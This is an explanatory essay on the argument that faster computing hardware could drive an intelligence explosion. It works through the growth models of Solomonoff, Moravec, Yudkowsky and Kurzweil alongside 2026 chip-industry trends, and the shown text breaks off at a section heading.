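# Intelligence explosion through better computing hardware: the feedback loop between knowledge and computing speed

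## The argument and the ideas it uses

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, in which machines improve their own successors. One of the older arguments for it is based on improvements in computing hardware. People who know more about physics, materials and circuits can build faster computers. Faster computers let them make discoveries sooner, and they use those discoveries to build even faster computers. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, formulated the argument mathematically in 1985, as did the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1999.

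The argument depends on two quantities, knowledge (W in the equations) and computing speed (V). Knowledge is whatever people or machines know that helps to design and build computers. The models greatly simplify it by treating it as a single number. Computing speed is how much calculation a computer does per second, or per second per dollar. The hardware loop is the cycle in which knowledge increases computing speed, which in turn increases knowledge.

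A weak form of the loop has run for decades, since engineers lay out each generation of chips with software that runs on the previous one. For most of that time, though, humans did the thinking, and faster computers don't speed up human brains. The argument concerns what happens once the researchers run on the hardware too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave a very short version in 1996, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers this line of reasoning the most compelling one for a singularity. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because each doubling takes researchers two years of work. Now suppose the researchers are programs that start out equal to humans and always run on the newest machines. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. The sum 2 + 1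 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years.

Hutter points out an odd consequence of the argument. If it is valid, Moore's law (the regular doubling it starts from) implies its own breakdown, because the doubling would speed up, whereas most people expect it to slow down. Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 essay as obsolete and, as the philosopher David Chalmers notes, stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends. The arithmetic is sound, but its assumptions may not hold in the real world.

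### The premises

Written out, the argument needs at least five things to be true.

1. Knowledge improves hardware. Hardly anyone disputes this, but the loop also needs the improvement to arrive soon, so the test is how short a generation of hardware can become.
2. The thinking that produces knowledge can run on hardware. Hutter assumes that a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate everything in nature, the human mind included. That is probably more than the loop requires, and what it does require, determinism in particular, needs separate examination.
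3. Faster hardware then produces knowledge faster. This is the step from "two years" to "two years of the researchers' own time". It holds to the extent that research consists of thinking, and it weakens wherever researchers have to wait for the world to answer.
4. The gain from each new piece of knowledge does not shrink too quickly. If every doubling of speed takes far more research than the last, the extra speed goes into keeping the old pace. The history of research costs is the main evidence on this.
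5. Physical limits are far off. No loop can pass them, so how much room physics leaves decides how far even a very strong one could go.

Premise 2 is nearly all or nothing, because without it the loop still includes human brains, and their speed limits how fast it runs. Premises 3 and 4 can hold partly, which would weaken the loop but not eliminate it. Most of the quantitative disagreement is about how much weaker it would be.

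### Good's machine and the faster researcher

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion is a different, older one by the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could then design an even better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

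In Good's argument, each machine is cleverer than its designer and can think of things the designer could not. The hardware loop can work with a researcher that is no cleverer than the people it replaces and has the same ideas in the same order, only sooner. Hutter calls a rapid rise in computational resources a speed explosion, and a rapid rise in intelligence an intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats the two as logically independent, so either could happen without the other. He does not count an increase in speed with no other relevant change as an increase in intelligence.

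Because the two arguments are independent, evidence against one does not necessarily count against the other. A permanent halt in chip progress would end the hardware loop but would not refute Good's argument, because better software might still produce a cleverer machine on the same computers. Conversely, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster reaches results much earlier, but only results that a researcher of the same ability could eventually have reached at normal speed.

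In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good estimated that a computer's pulse rate was perhaps a million times the brain's, but still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", doing very many things at once. Chalmers thinks that the explosions in speed and intelligence work particularly well together. If a machine can produce, within two years of its own time, a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and if this can go on indefinitely, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four calendar years. Chalmers does not expect this to happen literally, because it is physically impossible, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

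### Moore's law and its state in 2026

The regular doubling in Yudkowsky's version is a loose form of Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, plotted the number of components on chips from 1959 to 1965 and found roughly a straight line on logarithmic paper. He extended the line to predict a doubling every year, from about 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. The law describes the number of transistors on a chip, but for a long time it could also be used for speed, because smaller transistors switched faster without giving off more heat per unit of area. That ended in the early 2000s, when clock speeds levelled off at about 3.5 billion cycles per second because faster chips produced more heat than anyone could affordably remove. Since then, added computing power has come mostly from doing more calculations in parallel.

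By 2026 the shrinking had slowed considerably. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, started volume production of its N2 process in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. TSMC (2025) promises a gain of just over 20% in logic density from the next full generation, A14, planned for production from 2028. At that rate density would take roughly eight to ten years to double. For the step after that, A13, due in 2029, TSMC (2026) gives an area saving of only 6%. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that improvements in scaling, power consumption and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl" while massive research efforts bring small gains. The industry still plans further shrinking. Imec, a Belgian research centre for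 chip technology, has a roadmap that extends to 0.3nm processes in 2038, as reported by Shilov (2026) in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

Yet the amount of computing a dollar buys is still growing at about the old pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's method page, *Chip performance per dollar*, gives a range of 36% to 66%. It cautions that the figure uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, and that nearly all the growth came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of NVIDIA chips.

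Some of the growth in computing power per processor now comes from joining more silicon together. NVIDIA's Rubin processor has 336 billion transistors on two dies in a single package, and each die is as large as the manufacturing equipment allows. Its predecessor had 208 billion, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026). TSMC expects its largest packages to grow from 5.5 times the maximum size of a single die to 14 times by 2028.

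The argument requires only that V rise, whether or not smaller transistors are the reason, so the slowdown of Moore's law in the strict sense does not refute it. It is much less clear how long packaging and better chip design can substitute for shrinking transistors. By Epoch AI's count, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, well above the factor of 1.49 for performance per dollar. Most of the difference comes from buyers spending more, which adds computers without adding to knowledge of how to build them.

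### How a chip comes about

The generation time is how long one full turn of the loop takes, from the start of work on a better machine to that machine's use in research. Engineers first specify what the chip has to do, then use software to help turn the specification into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them. A new manufacturing process can force them to redo much of this work. Chip designers will need new tools, new circuit blocks and new methods to get the full benefit of TSMC's A14 process, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), whereas the A13 process lets them keep their A14 designs almost unchanged.

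Lithography transfers the layout to silicon. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, one layer of the chip at a time. It uses extreme ultraviolet light for the finest layers. A newer type of machine, High-NA, can print finer detail, but TSMC has no plans to use it through 2029. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, described it as very expensive.

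Fabrication covers the steps before and after those exposures. The factory, or fab, repeatedly deposits material on the wafer, etches it away and alters its electrical properties until the layers are complete. Workers and machines then test the chips, cut them apart and package them. When the process is new, engineers also have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that bringing a new technology into existing fabs and printing a stock of chips would take many months, and that building a new fab would take years. Production can grow quickly once the fabs are built. TSMC had five fabs for its 2nm process due to begin ramping up in 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026).

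Finally, the chips go into servers, and the servers go into a data centre with its own power supply and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes roughly two years to build, though construction can start before the chips exist.

Design is the only one of these steps that is mainly thinking. A researcher who thinks ten times faster does not make a wafer move through the fab ten times faster, at least not directly. If part of the generation time stays fixed however fast researchers think, the doublings in Yudkowsky's series cannot get shorter than that part, and their sum no longer stays below four years.

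### Three kinds of growth

Three kinds of growth differ in whether their doubling times keep getting shorter, and how quickly. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In doubly exponential growth, the percentage growth rate grows exponentially, so each doubling is shorter than the last. In hyperbolic growth, doublings shorten so quickly that the quantity approaches infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. In the table, all three start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

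| Year | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 40 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | no finite value |
| 6 | 8 | 128 | – |
| 8 | 16 | 32,768 | – |

With t as the year, the formulas are 2^(t/2), 2^(2^(t/2) − 1) and 4/(4 − t). The hyperbolic column matches Yudkowsky's series exactly, doubling at year 2, year 3 and year 3.5. Doublings also get shorter in the middle column (2 years, then about 1.2, then about 0.8), but they shrink so slowly that their total length has no limit, so the curve becomes very steep but stays finite at every date.

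In most of the cases, the rate of improvement is proportional to capability V raised to a power p, the growth exponent: dV/dt = gV^p, where g is a constant. Sandberg explains in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, which applies the same equation to knowledge, that growth is exponential when p is exactly 1 and that any p above 1 gives a singularity. The hyperbolic column has p = 2 and g = ¼. With p = 1.1 and the same g, the singularity arrives after 40 years instead of 4. Doubly exponential growth falls in the narrow gap between p = 1 and everything above it, so small changes in a model's assumptions can move it from one column to another.

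Data from the early years do little to distinguish the columns. At year 3 the columns' values are 2.8, 3.6 and 4. Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66% growth a year compounds to between 2.5 and 4.6 over three years, which includes all three values.

A reader can take the third column seriously without believing that computing speed will become infinite. Sandberg compares the infinite speed to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying. A hyperbolic model may describe growth well and fail only near the singularity, where some factor it leaves out becomes dominant.

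### Four views of where the loop leads

Solomonoff and Moravec built models in which the loop makes computing speed infinite in a finite time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the growth rate to keep rising, but he finds infinite knowledge too unlikely and so predicts doubly exponential growth without a singularity. A third view is that the loop slows because each advance takes more work than the last. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, which states that the number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of the total investment in science. Forethought treats better chip technology as one of three loops, which probably starts after a faster loop in AI software and before a slower one in which robots build the chip factories.

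## The view that the loop runs away in finite time

Yudkowsky's 1996 argument depends on measuring time as the researchers experience it. In the wording that Hutter quotes, computing speed first doubles every two years, then "every two years of work", and finally "every two subjective years of work". The doubling times of 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years follow only from the last wording. The history of computing can't show which wording is correct, because all chips so far have come from people thinking at human speed, for whom a subjective year of work takes a calendar year.

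### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, made the change of clock explicit with an imaginary version of Intel. The engineers are uploads, human minds that run as software on chips from their own factories. Their customers, investors and the rest of the economy run on those chips too. Robots give them hands and senses that speed up at the same rate.

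Let t be ordinary time and y the subjective time that has passed for the engineers. If Moore's law holds in subjective time, their computing speed is V = e^y, in units that absorb the constants. Faster chips also fit more subjective time into each ordinary year, so dy/dt = V. Substituting for V gives dy/dt = e^y, which integrates to y = −ln(T − t), so V = 1/(T − t), where the date T depends on the starting point. Both y and V become infinite at T. Yudkowsky used a doubling time of eighteen months, so the doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4½ months and so on, for a total of three years.

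That series assumes that the engineers move to faster machines only when speed has doubled. In the differential equation, they benefit from every small improvement immediately, so the singularity arrives after about 2.2 years instead of three. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, reached the same figure with a slightly different model, in which the level of AI, A, grows as A' = kA² once AI systems replace the human engineers. With processor performance as the measure of A and the same eighteen-month doubling time, the singularity comes 2.16 years after machines match humans. Kendiukhov put that match ten years away, guessing that a human brain computes about a hundred times as much as a leading supercomputer of the time, but offered these numbers only as an illustration.

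Yudkowsky distinguished the imaginary Intel, whose engineers are uploads, from the real one, whose engineers merely use computers. He tested the difference by changing the computing power and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. He guessed that if the real engineers of 2008 had to work with computers from 1998, a doubling would take nineteen months instead of eighteen, and that if they received sealed machines from 2018, it would take seventeen. If the uploaded engineers received chips from six doublings ahead, they would do everything 64 times faster.

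In a comment on the essay, Jed, who had worked in process engineering at Intel, disputed the guess about the real company. Engineers rely on physical simulations to find the slowest paths through a chip, and Jed estimated that design cycles shorten roughly in proportion to computing power, so computers from ten years ahead would have made them hundreds of times shorter. But Jed assumed that more computing power would not speed up the development of new manufacturing processes, where much of the work is physical experiment. Those processes limit how many transistors fit on a chip, so even on Jed's estimate, extra computing power would not have done much for Moore's law in the strict sense.

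The change of clock also applies when research goes badly. Suppose that chip development by humans would have stagnated from 2020 to 2030, until someone made a breakthrough. The uploads get stuck at the same point for ten subjective years, which last about eight weeks if they run 64 times faster than humans. An obstacle therefore delays the singularity very little if thinking and experimenting at the faster pace can overcome it, although an obstacle that nobody can overcome still stops it.

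Yudkowsky did not consider any of this realistic, and said that known physics rules out infinite computation in finite time. He also thought that considering only faster researchers avoids the difficult question of what happens when minds become smarter. The thought experiment does show that if all of research, including physical work and instruments, ran on the hardware it improves, computing speed that grows exponentially in the researchers' own time would become infinite at a finite calendar date. The requirement that physical work and instruments speed up too is very demanding, and the 1996 version doesn't mention it.

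### Solomonoff's growing research community

The first mathematical version, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is more than a decade older and includes a budget. Later writers often credit the halving series itself to this paper. Hutter calls the series "Solomonoff's law", and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, presents it as Solomonoff's toy model. But the 1985 paper gives only the first step of the series, remarking that the cost of computing will halve every two years instead of every four once the artificial research community is as large as the human one. The rest of its argument is in equations.

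Researchers in Solomonoff's model don't become faster. They become more numerous. Training the first very intelligent machine is expensive, but its owners can copy the contents of its memory into a second machine cheaply, so another researcher costs little more than the hardware. The model has two variables. C is the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, and starts at 1, the size of the human community. The other, x, is the amount of computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. Then:

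C' = Rx

(ln x)' = AC

The first equation describes how spending on machines adds researchers. R is the yearly spending, in units where R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. In the second equation, the percentage growth rate of computing per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling the community halves the doubling time. Computing per dollar was doubling every four years with a community of size 1, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173 per year.

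To combine the equations, write the second as x' = ACx and divide the first by it. Time drops out, leaving dC/dx = R/(AC), or AC dC = R dx. Integrating from the starting values gives A(C² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1). This says how cheap computing has become by the time the community reaches a given size. Using it to replace Rx in the first equation gives

C' = A(C² − 1)/2 + R.

When C is large, the right-hand side is close to (A/2)C², so the growth exponent is 2, as in Yudkowsky's model. Any positive R leads to a singularity. If R is zero, no machines join the community, C stays at 1, and computing keeps doubling every four years.

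The date of the singularity is the integral of dC/(A(C² − 1)/2 + R) from C = 1 to infinity. The dates in Solomonoff's paper, which Sandberg repeats, are slightly later than the exact ones:

| Spending R | Years to the singularity, by direct integration | Years, as printed in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.52 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.00 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.38 | 21.51 |

Solomonoff does not say how he calculated his figures. The discrepancy is little more than a tenth of a year in each case and does not affect the argument.

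The timing of the singularity depends only weakly on spending. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the singularity take less than five times as long to arrive, because a community that can't afford many machines now can wait until they are cheaper. At very low budgets, each tenfold cut adds about 13 years, roughly the time computing takes to become ten times cheaper at the old rate. The doubling time matters more. For R = 0.1, shortening it from four years to 1.7, Epoch AI's recent estimate for AI chips, means the singularity arrives after about six years instead of eleven.

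Solomonoff also estimated costs and dates for the model. He guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, his rough stand-in for the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million around 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which gives a singularity about eleven years later. The next table shows the equations' results over those eleven years.

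| Years from the start | Community C | Computing per dollar x | Time for x to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 | 2 weeks |
| 10.99 | 1,000 | 870,000 | 1.5 days |

Solomonoff did not expect the model to hold to the end. He wrote that infinities like this one in science usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He forecast that the community would grow by a factor of at least 100 in the eleven years, which takes the equations as far as the fourth row. By then computing per dollar has improved by nearly four orders of magnitude, on top of the three needed to reach the starting point. Solomonoff thought that technologies then on the horizon could supply several orders of magnitude. He wrote that there was only a faith based on past performance for anything beyond them.

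The last column looks like a bigger problem for the forecast. In the fourth row, the amount of computing that buyers get for their money doubles every two weeks, but a new chip technology takes many months to pass through even an existing factory. The model leaves out this delay. In the model, a discovery lowers the price of computing immediately, and new machines start work as soon as someone pays for them. This simplification makes little difference in the first two rows, but most of the fourth row's result depends on it. A factor of 100 within eleven years therefore seems too optimistic, even if one accepts the rest of the model.

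Solomonoff reconsidered his hardware estimates in two ways, which he expected to partly cancel out. The hardware for one human-level machine might cost three to ten times more than he had assumed. But a machine equal to the whole community might need far less hardware than ten thousand brains' worth. Human scientists communicate through speech, a very narrow channel, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything in complete detail. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times the science. The economic models that Ord describes assume the opposite, that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

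### Moravec's equations for knowledge

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) leaves out money and the number of researchers, and models only knowledge, W, and computing speed, V. (Vernor Vinge is the science fiction writer who popularized the term "technological singularity".) Moravec first assumes that each additional unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so that V = exp(W). He chooses units that avoid constants, which makes one unit of time the time in which speed grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, when humans do all the research. If speed doubles every two years, that is about 2.9 years.

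The models differ only in who produces the knowledge. If a constant number of humans work at a steady pace without help, knowledge grows at a constant rate:

W' = 1, so W = t and V = exp(t).

This is Moore's law in its loose form, a regular exponential. If computers do all the research, and produce knowledge in proportion to their speed, then W' = V = exp(W). Separating the variables gives exp(−W) dW = dt, and integrating gives exp(−W) = −t, where t is negative and runs up to zero. So

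W = ln(−1/t) and V = −1/t,

with a singularity at t = 0. Yudkowsky's equation for the uploaded engineers is the same one with subjective time in place of knowledge.

The version that Moravec considered most realistic has humans working steadily while the growing contribution of computers gradually overtakes theirs: W' = 1 + V. Now dW/(1 + exp(W)) = dt. The left side integrates to −ln(1 + exp(−W)), and setting this equal to t gives

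W = ln(1/(exp(−t) − 1)) and V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1).

Long before t = 0, this V is almost exactly exp(t), the old Moore's law, and close to t = 0 it is almost exactly −1/t. One formula covers both regimes, so no separate event has to start the explosion.

It also lets us calculate how much warning an observer would get. In these units, V reaches 1 when computers contribute as much new knowledge as all human researchers. The singularity comes ln 2 units later, which is one doubling time at the old human pace, or two years if speed used to double every two years. When computers contribute a tenth as much as humans, about seven years remain and speed is growing only 10% faster than it used to. When they contribute a hundredth as much, about thirteen years remain and speed is growing only 1% faster. Nobody could detect a change of 1%, or probably even 10%, in data as uncertain as Epoch AI's estimates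 of chip performance per dollar.

Present growth rates are therefore weak evidence for or against the model. Kendiukhov argues more generally that, whatever one assumes about how growth depends on the engineers' intelligence, some choice of constant will reproduce today's exponential trend, so we can't tell from the trend what happens after machines take over the engineering. Kendiukhov hopes the change will be gradual enough for people to see growth start to accelerate before machines reach human level. In Moravec's mixed model, people would see this acceleration, but quite late.

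### How weak the feedback can be

Moravec based V = exp(W) on innovations that don't interfere with each other, and wrote that it is "surely too optimistic". A better algorithm might get the same result with half the computation, a better processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of circuits, and a better type of circuit might fit twice as many into the same space. These gains multiply, so ten such doublings make a computer about a thousand times faster. But a lot of new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect; for example, a tenfold improvement to a method that everyone is about to abandon is useless. Moravec added that merely searching a growing stock of knowledge may take more and more computation.

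Moravec then weakened the assumption to see when the singularity would disappear. It still occurred with V = exp(√W) and V = exp(W^¼), but later. If computers alone produce the knowledge and V starts at 1, the singularity comes after 1 unit of time under the original assumption, 2 under the first weaker one and 24 under the second. It disappeared only when he weakened the assumption to V = W, where each unit of knowledge adds a fixed amount of speed instead of multiplying it.

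The reason lies in how long knowledge takes to double. To go from W to 2W, the computers have to add another W, which at speed V takes very roughly W/V. If V = W, this ratio is constant, because a computer that is a thousand times faster also has a thousand times as much knowledge to add. Every doubling then takes equally long, and knowledge grows exponentially. (With the steady human contribution included, W' = W + 1 and W = exp(t) − 1.) If V = W², the ratio is 1/W, which halves each time W doubles. The doubling times then shrink like Yudkowsky's 2, 1, ½, and their sum is finite.

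Moravec had a concrete case in mind for V = W². Suppose that the power of each computer grows only in proportion to knowledge, and that the number of computers grows in proportion to knowledge too. Total computing power is then the product of the two. With the human contribution included,

W' = W² + 1, so dW/(1 + W²) = dt, arctan W = t and W = tan t.

Speed is V = tan² t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2, about 1.57 time units after the start. (The tangent's later singularities have no meaning here.) This surprised Moravec, who had not expected speed to become infinite in finite time in any case between V = W and V = W². However, half of the exponent comes from building more computers rather than better ones, and someone has to pay for them and power them.

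If V = W² holds literally and humans alone add knowledge at a steady rate, computing speed grows only as the square of time, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. People living through that would say that Moore's law was dying. Yet the same relation gives a singularity once computers produce the knowledge. Ord concludes from Moravec's work that the original trend does not have to be exponential, since quadratic improvement is enough, though linear improvement is not. The present slowdown in chip technology therefore counts against this view only if it is severe enough, or if it comes from something that more thinking can't fix.

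Four years later Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the whole family to one equation in a single quantity x, which starts at 1:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with the solution x = (n/(n − t))^n.

The growth exponent p is (n + 1)/n, and the singularity occurs at t = n. With an exponent of 2, n = 1 and the singularity occurs after one unit of time; with an exponent of 1.01, it occurs after 100 units. As n increases, the exponent approaches 1, the solution approaches the ordinary exponential e^t, and the time until the singularity grows without limit.

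Every exponent p above 1 gives a singularity, but this is less important than it sounds. With an exponent of 1.01, x reaches 2^100, or about 10^30, after 50 units of time, halfway to the singularity. An ordinary exponential would reach about 5 × 10^21 in the same time. Both numbers are huge, and any physical limit on computing below them would end the two kinds of growth at similar times, so a singularity beyond that limit would hardly matter. The view that the loop runs away gives a distinctive prediction about the coming decades only if p is well above 1.

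Moravec also explored the border between equations that reach a singularity and those that don't. Multiplying x by 1 + log x gives dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which produces doubly exponential growth. Squaring the factor 1 + log x brings the singularity back. Adding further logarithms brings the equation ever closer to the border, and Moravec wondered about a function barely faster than linear yet "infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity".

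Real progress will not follow any of these formulas exactly, but it doesn't have to for the loop to run away in finite time. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) states the condition as an inequality. If a capability I always improves at a rate of at least aI^p, with a positive constant a and an exponent p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than I(0)^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)), where I(0) is its starting value. Starting from 1 with p = 2 and a = ¼, this gives the four years of Yudkowsky's series. If the rate never exceeds aI^p with p at or below 1, there is no singularity. The first condition allows irregular progress but not a permanent ceiling, because the rate has to be at least aI^p however high the capability gets.

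Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate p from records of progress by plotting the rate of improvement against capability on logarithmic scales and measuring the slope. For the hardware loop, this would be informative only once machines do a noticeable share of the research. Until then, the data mostly reflect the work of human researchers, which is a constant in Moravec's equations. The models also assume that the research needed for each gain follows a fixed rule and does not rise too steeply. The main reason to doubt this is the record of rising research costs.

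### What the infinity stands for

A natural objection is that a model which predicts infinite computing speed must be wrong. The economists Hakenes and Irmen applied a strict version of this objection to models in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself. They considered such a model plausible only if knowledge does not become infinite in finite time and did not start from nothing at a finite date in the past. Only an exponent of exactly 1 meets both conditions, since higher exponents fail the first and lower exponents fail the second. Sandberg, who reports this, thinks the conditions are too strict because they require a highly simplified model to hold for all time. In his view, a model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits the past and present than on whether it might break down in the future.

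This seems right, because biologists accept exponential models despite a similar flaw. An exponential describes the first hours of a bacterial colony very well, although it also implies that the bacteria will eventually outweigh the Earth. Advocates of singular models want them judged by the same standard. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes in a literal infinity. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011), which credits Solomonoff with the first paper on what he called the infinity point, describes the improvement factor expected in practice as finite but significant. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), conditions typically slow such growth long before the singularity, so that it follows an S-shaped curve.

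Even if this defence is right, it has a weakness, because we can't tell from the model where it stops applying. Human population is the best-known example. Several authors fitted its history to a hyperbola, the curve with p = 2. A 1960 paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, which Sandberg cites, gave the date of the singularity in its title: Friday, 13 November 2026. Although the curve had fitted the past well, the population had stopped following it by about 1970, more than half a century before that date and while still growing at an ordinary pace.

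Computing could depart from its curve just as early. If it doesn't, the date in the model depends little on where the growth stops. In Yudkowsky's series of 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, the first ten doublings make the researchers about a thousand times faster and take all but a day and a half of the four years. The next ten, up to a factor of a million, fit into that remaining day and a half. Raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million times human speed would therefore change the outcome enormously but move the date by less than two days.

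Ord similarly observes that hyperbolic growth will probably stop being a good model earlier than exponential growth, though not necessarily at a lower level. Someone who thinks the loop runs away in finite time can therefore accept that growth won't actually become infinite and still expect most of the increase within a short period. But they can't accept a fixed minimum for the generation time. Ten doublings in a day and a half leave less than four hours each, on average, to invent, manufacture and install the next machines. Ord also shows that any lower bound on the generation time, however short, rules out the singularity while still allowing growth to accelerate.

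## The view that growth accelerates without a singularity

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expects the hardware loop to keep speeding up without any quantity becoming infinite. He also calls the outcome a singularity, but he means change so rapid that unenhanced humans can't follow it, with growth rates that "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". Ord reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that every turn of the loop takes time, and that a mathematical singularity is possible only if that time shrinks towards zero.

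### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil's model uses the same two quantities as Moravec's. The clearest version is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Computing speed per unit of cost is proportional to knowledge, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed:

V = c₁W

W' = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives W' = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀exp(c₁c₂t). Knowledge and speed both grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Moravec found that the singularity disappears in this case, V = W.

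Kurzweil's model stays finite because it assumes V = c₁W. He calls this assumption conservative, since innovations usually multiply speed instead of adding to it. Moravec's V = exp(W) describes this multiplication, and it leads to a singularity. The appendix also shows that if knowledge grows at the rate C^W, with C above 1, it becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C.

A constant doubling time did not fit his data, which showed doubling times getting shorter. He therefore added the money that people spend on computation, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially:

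N = c₃exp(c₄t)

W' = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃exp(c₄t)W

Dividing by W and integrating gives

W = W₀exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)exp(c₄t)),

where W₀ is now a constant and no longer the starting value, which is larger by a factor of exp(c₁c₂c₃/c₄). This is a double exponential. The percentage growth rate of knowledge, W'/W, equals c₁c₂N, so every doubling of spending halves the doubling time. Since spending never becomes infinite, the growth rate doesn't either.

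The 2001 essay has the same equations but a different solution. It gives speed as Ca(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t) and calls this a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula equals Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), which grows like exp(t²). Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same percentage. Sandberg cites the essay and also gives the solution as exp(Ct²), calling it a double exponential. The 2005 appendix has the correct form.

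The mistake did not affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because he made them with a separate formula, fitted to historical data, that is a true double exponential. Under that formula, $1,000 buys about 10^58 calculations per second in 2100. If the growth rate instead kept rising by the same amount per century as it did from 1900 to 2000, the figure would be about 10^43.

### Whether the data show a double exponential

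Kurzweil plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 bought, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

He attributed the long run of growth to a succession of technologies. Each one follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as its possibilities run out. Another takes over before it levels off completely. Moore's law describes the fifth technology in his series, integrated circuits, which followed mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

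Kurzweil's prediction was partly right. Transistors have been shrinking more slowly, although the slowdown came somewhat later than he expected, and performance per dollar has kept growing, but its growth has not kept accelerating. His fitted formula implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and about ten and a half months in 2026. Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips since 2023, and the shortest in its range is 1.4 years. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI counts only AI chips. Still, its estimate is slower than the one-year doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2001, although his formula implies that growth should be faster now.

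The model also understates how fast spending on computation grew. In the fitted formula, the growth rate of computing speed rises by only 1.2% a year. The model makes that growth rate proportional to spending, so it implies that spending also grew by 1.2% a year. The appendix puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. Spending would then have been about $280 billion in 1900, when computing meant people with mechanical calculators and the tabulating machines of the US census. The real figure must have been far smaller.

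One way to make the model consistent with the evidence that research gets harder is to assume that doubling spending raises the growth rate by much less than a factor of two. But rising spending would then accelerate growth less than Kurzweil's equations imply. The twentieth century is also a poor test of the feedback loop, because in the equations all new knowledge comes from computers, whereas people did nearly all of the research.

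### Sandberg's objection

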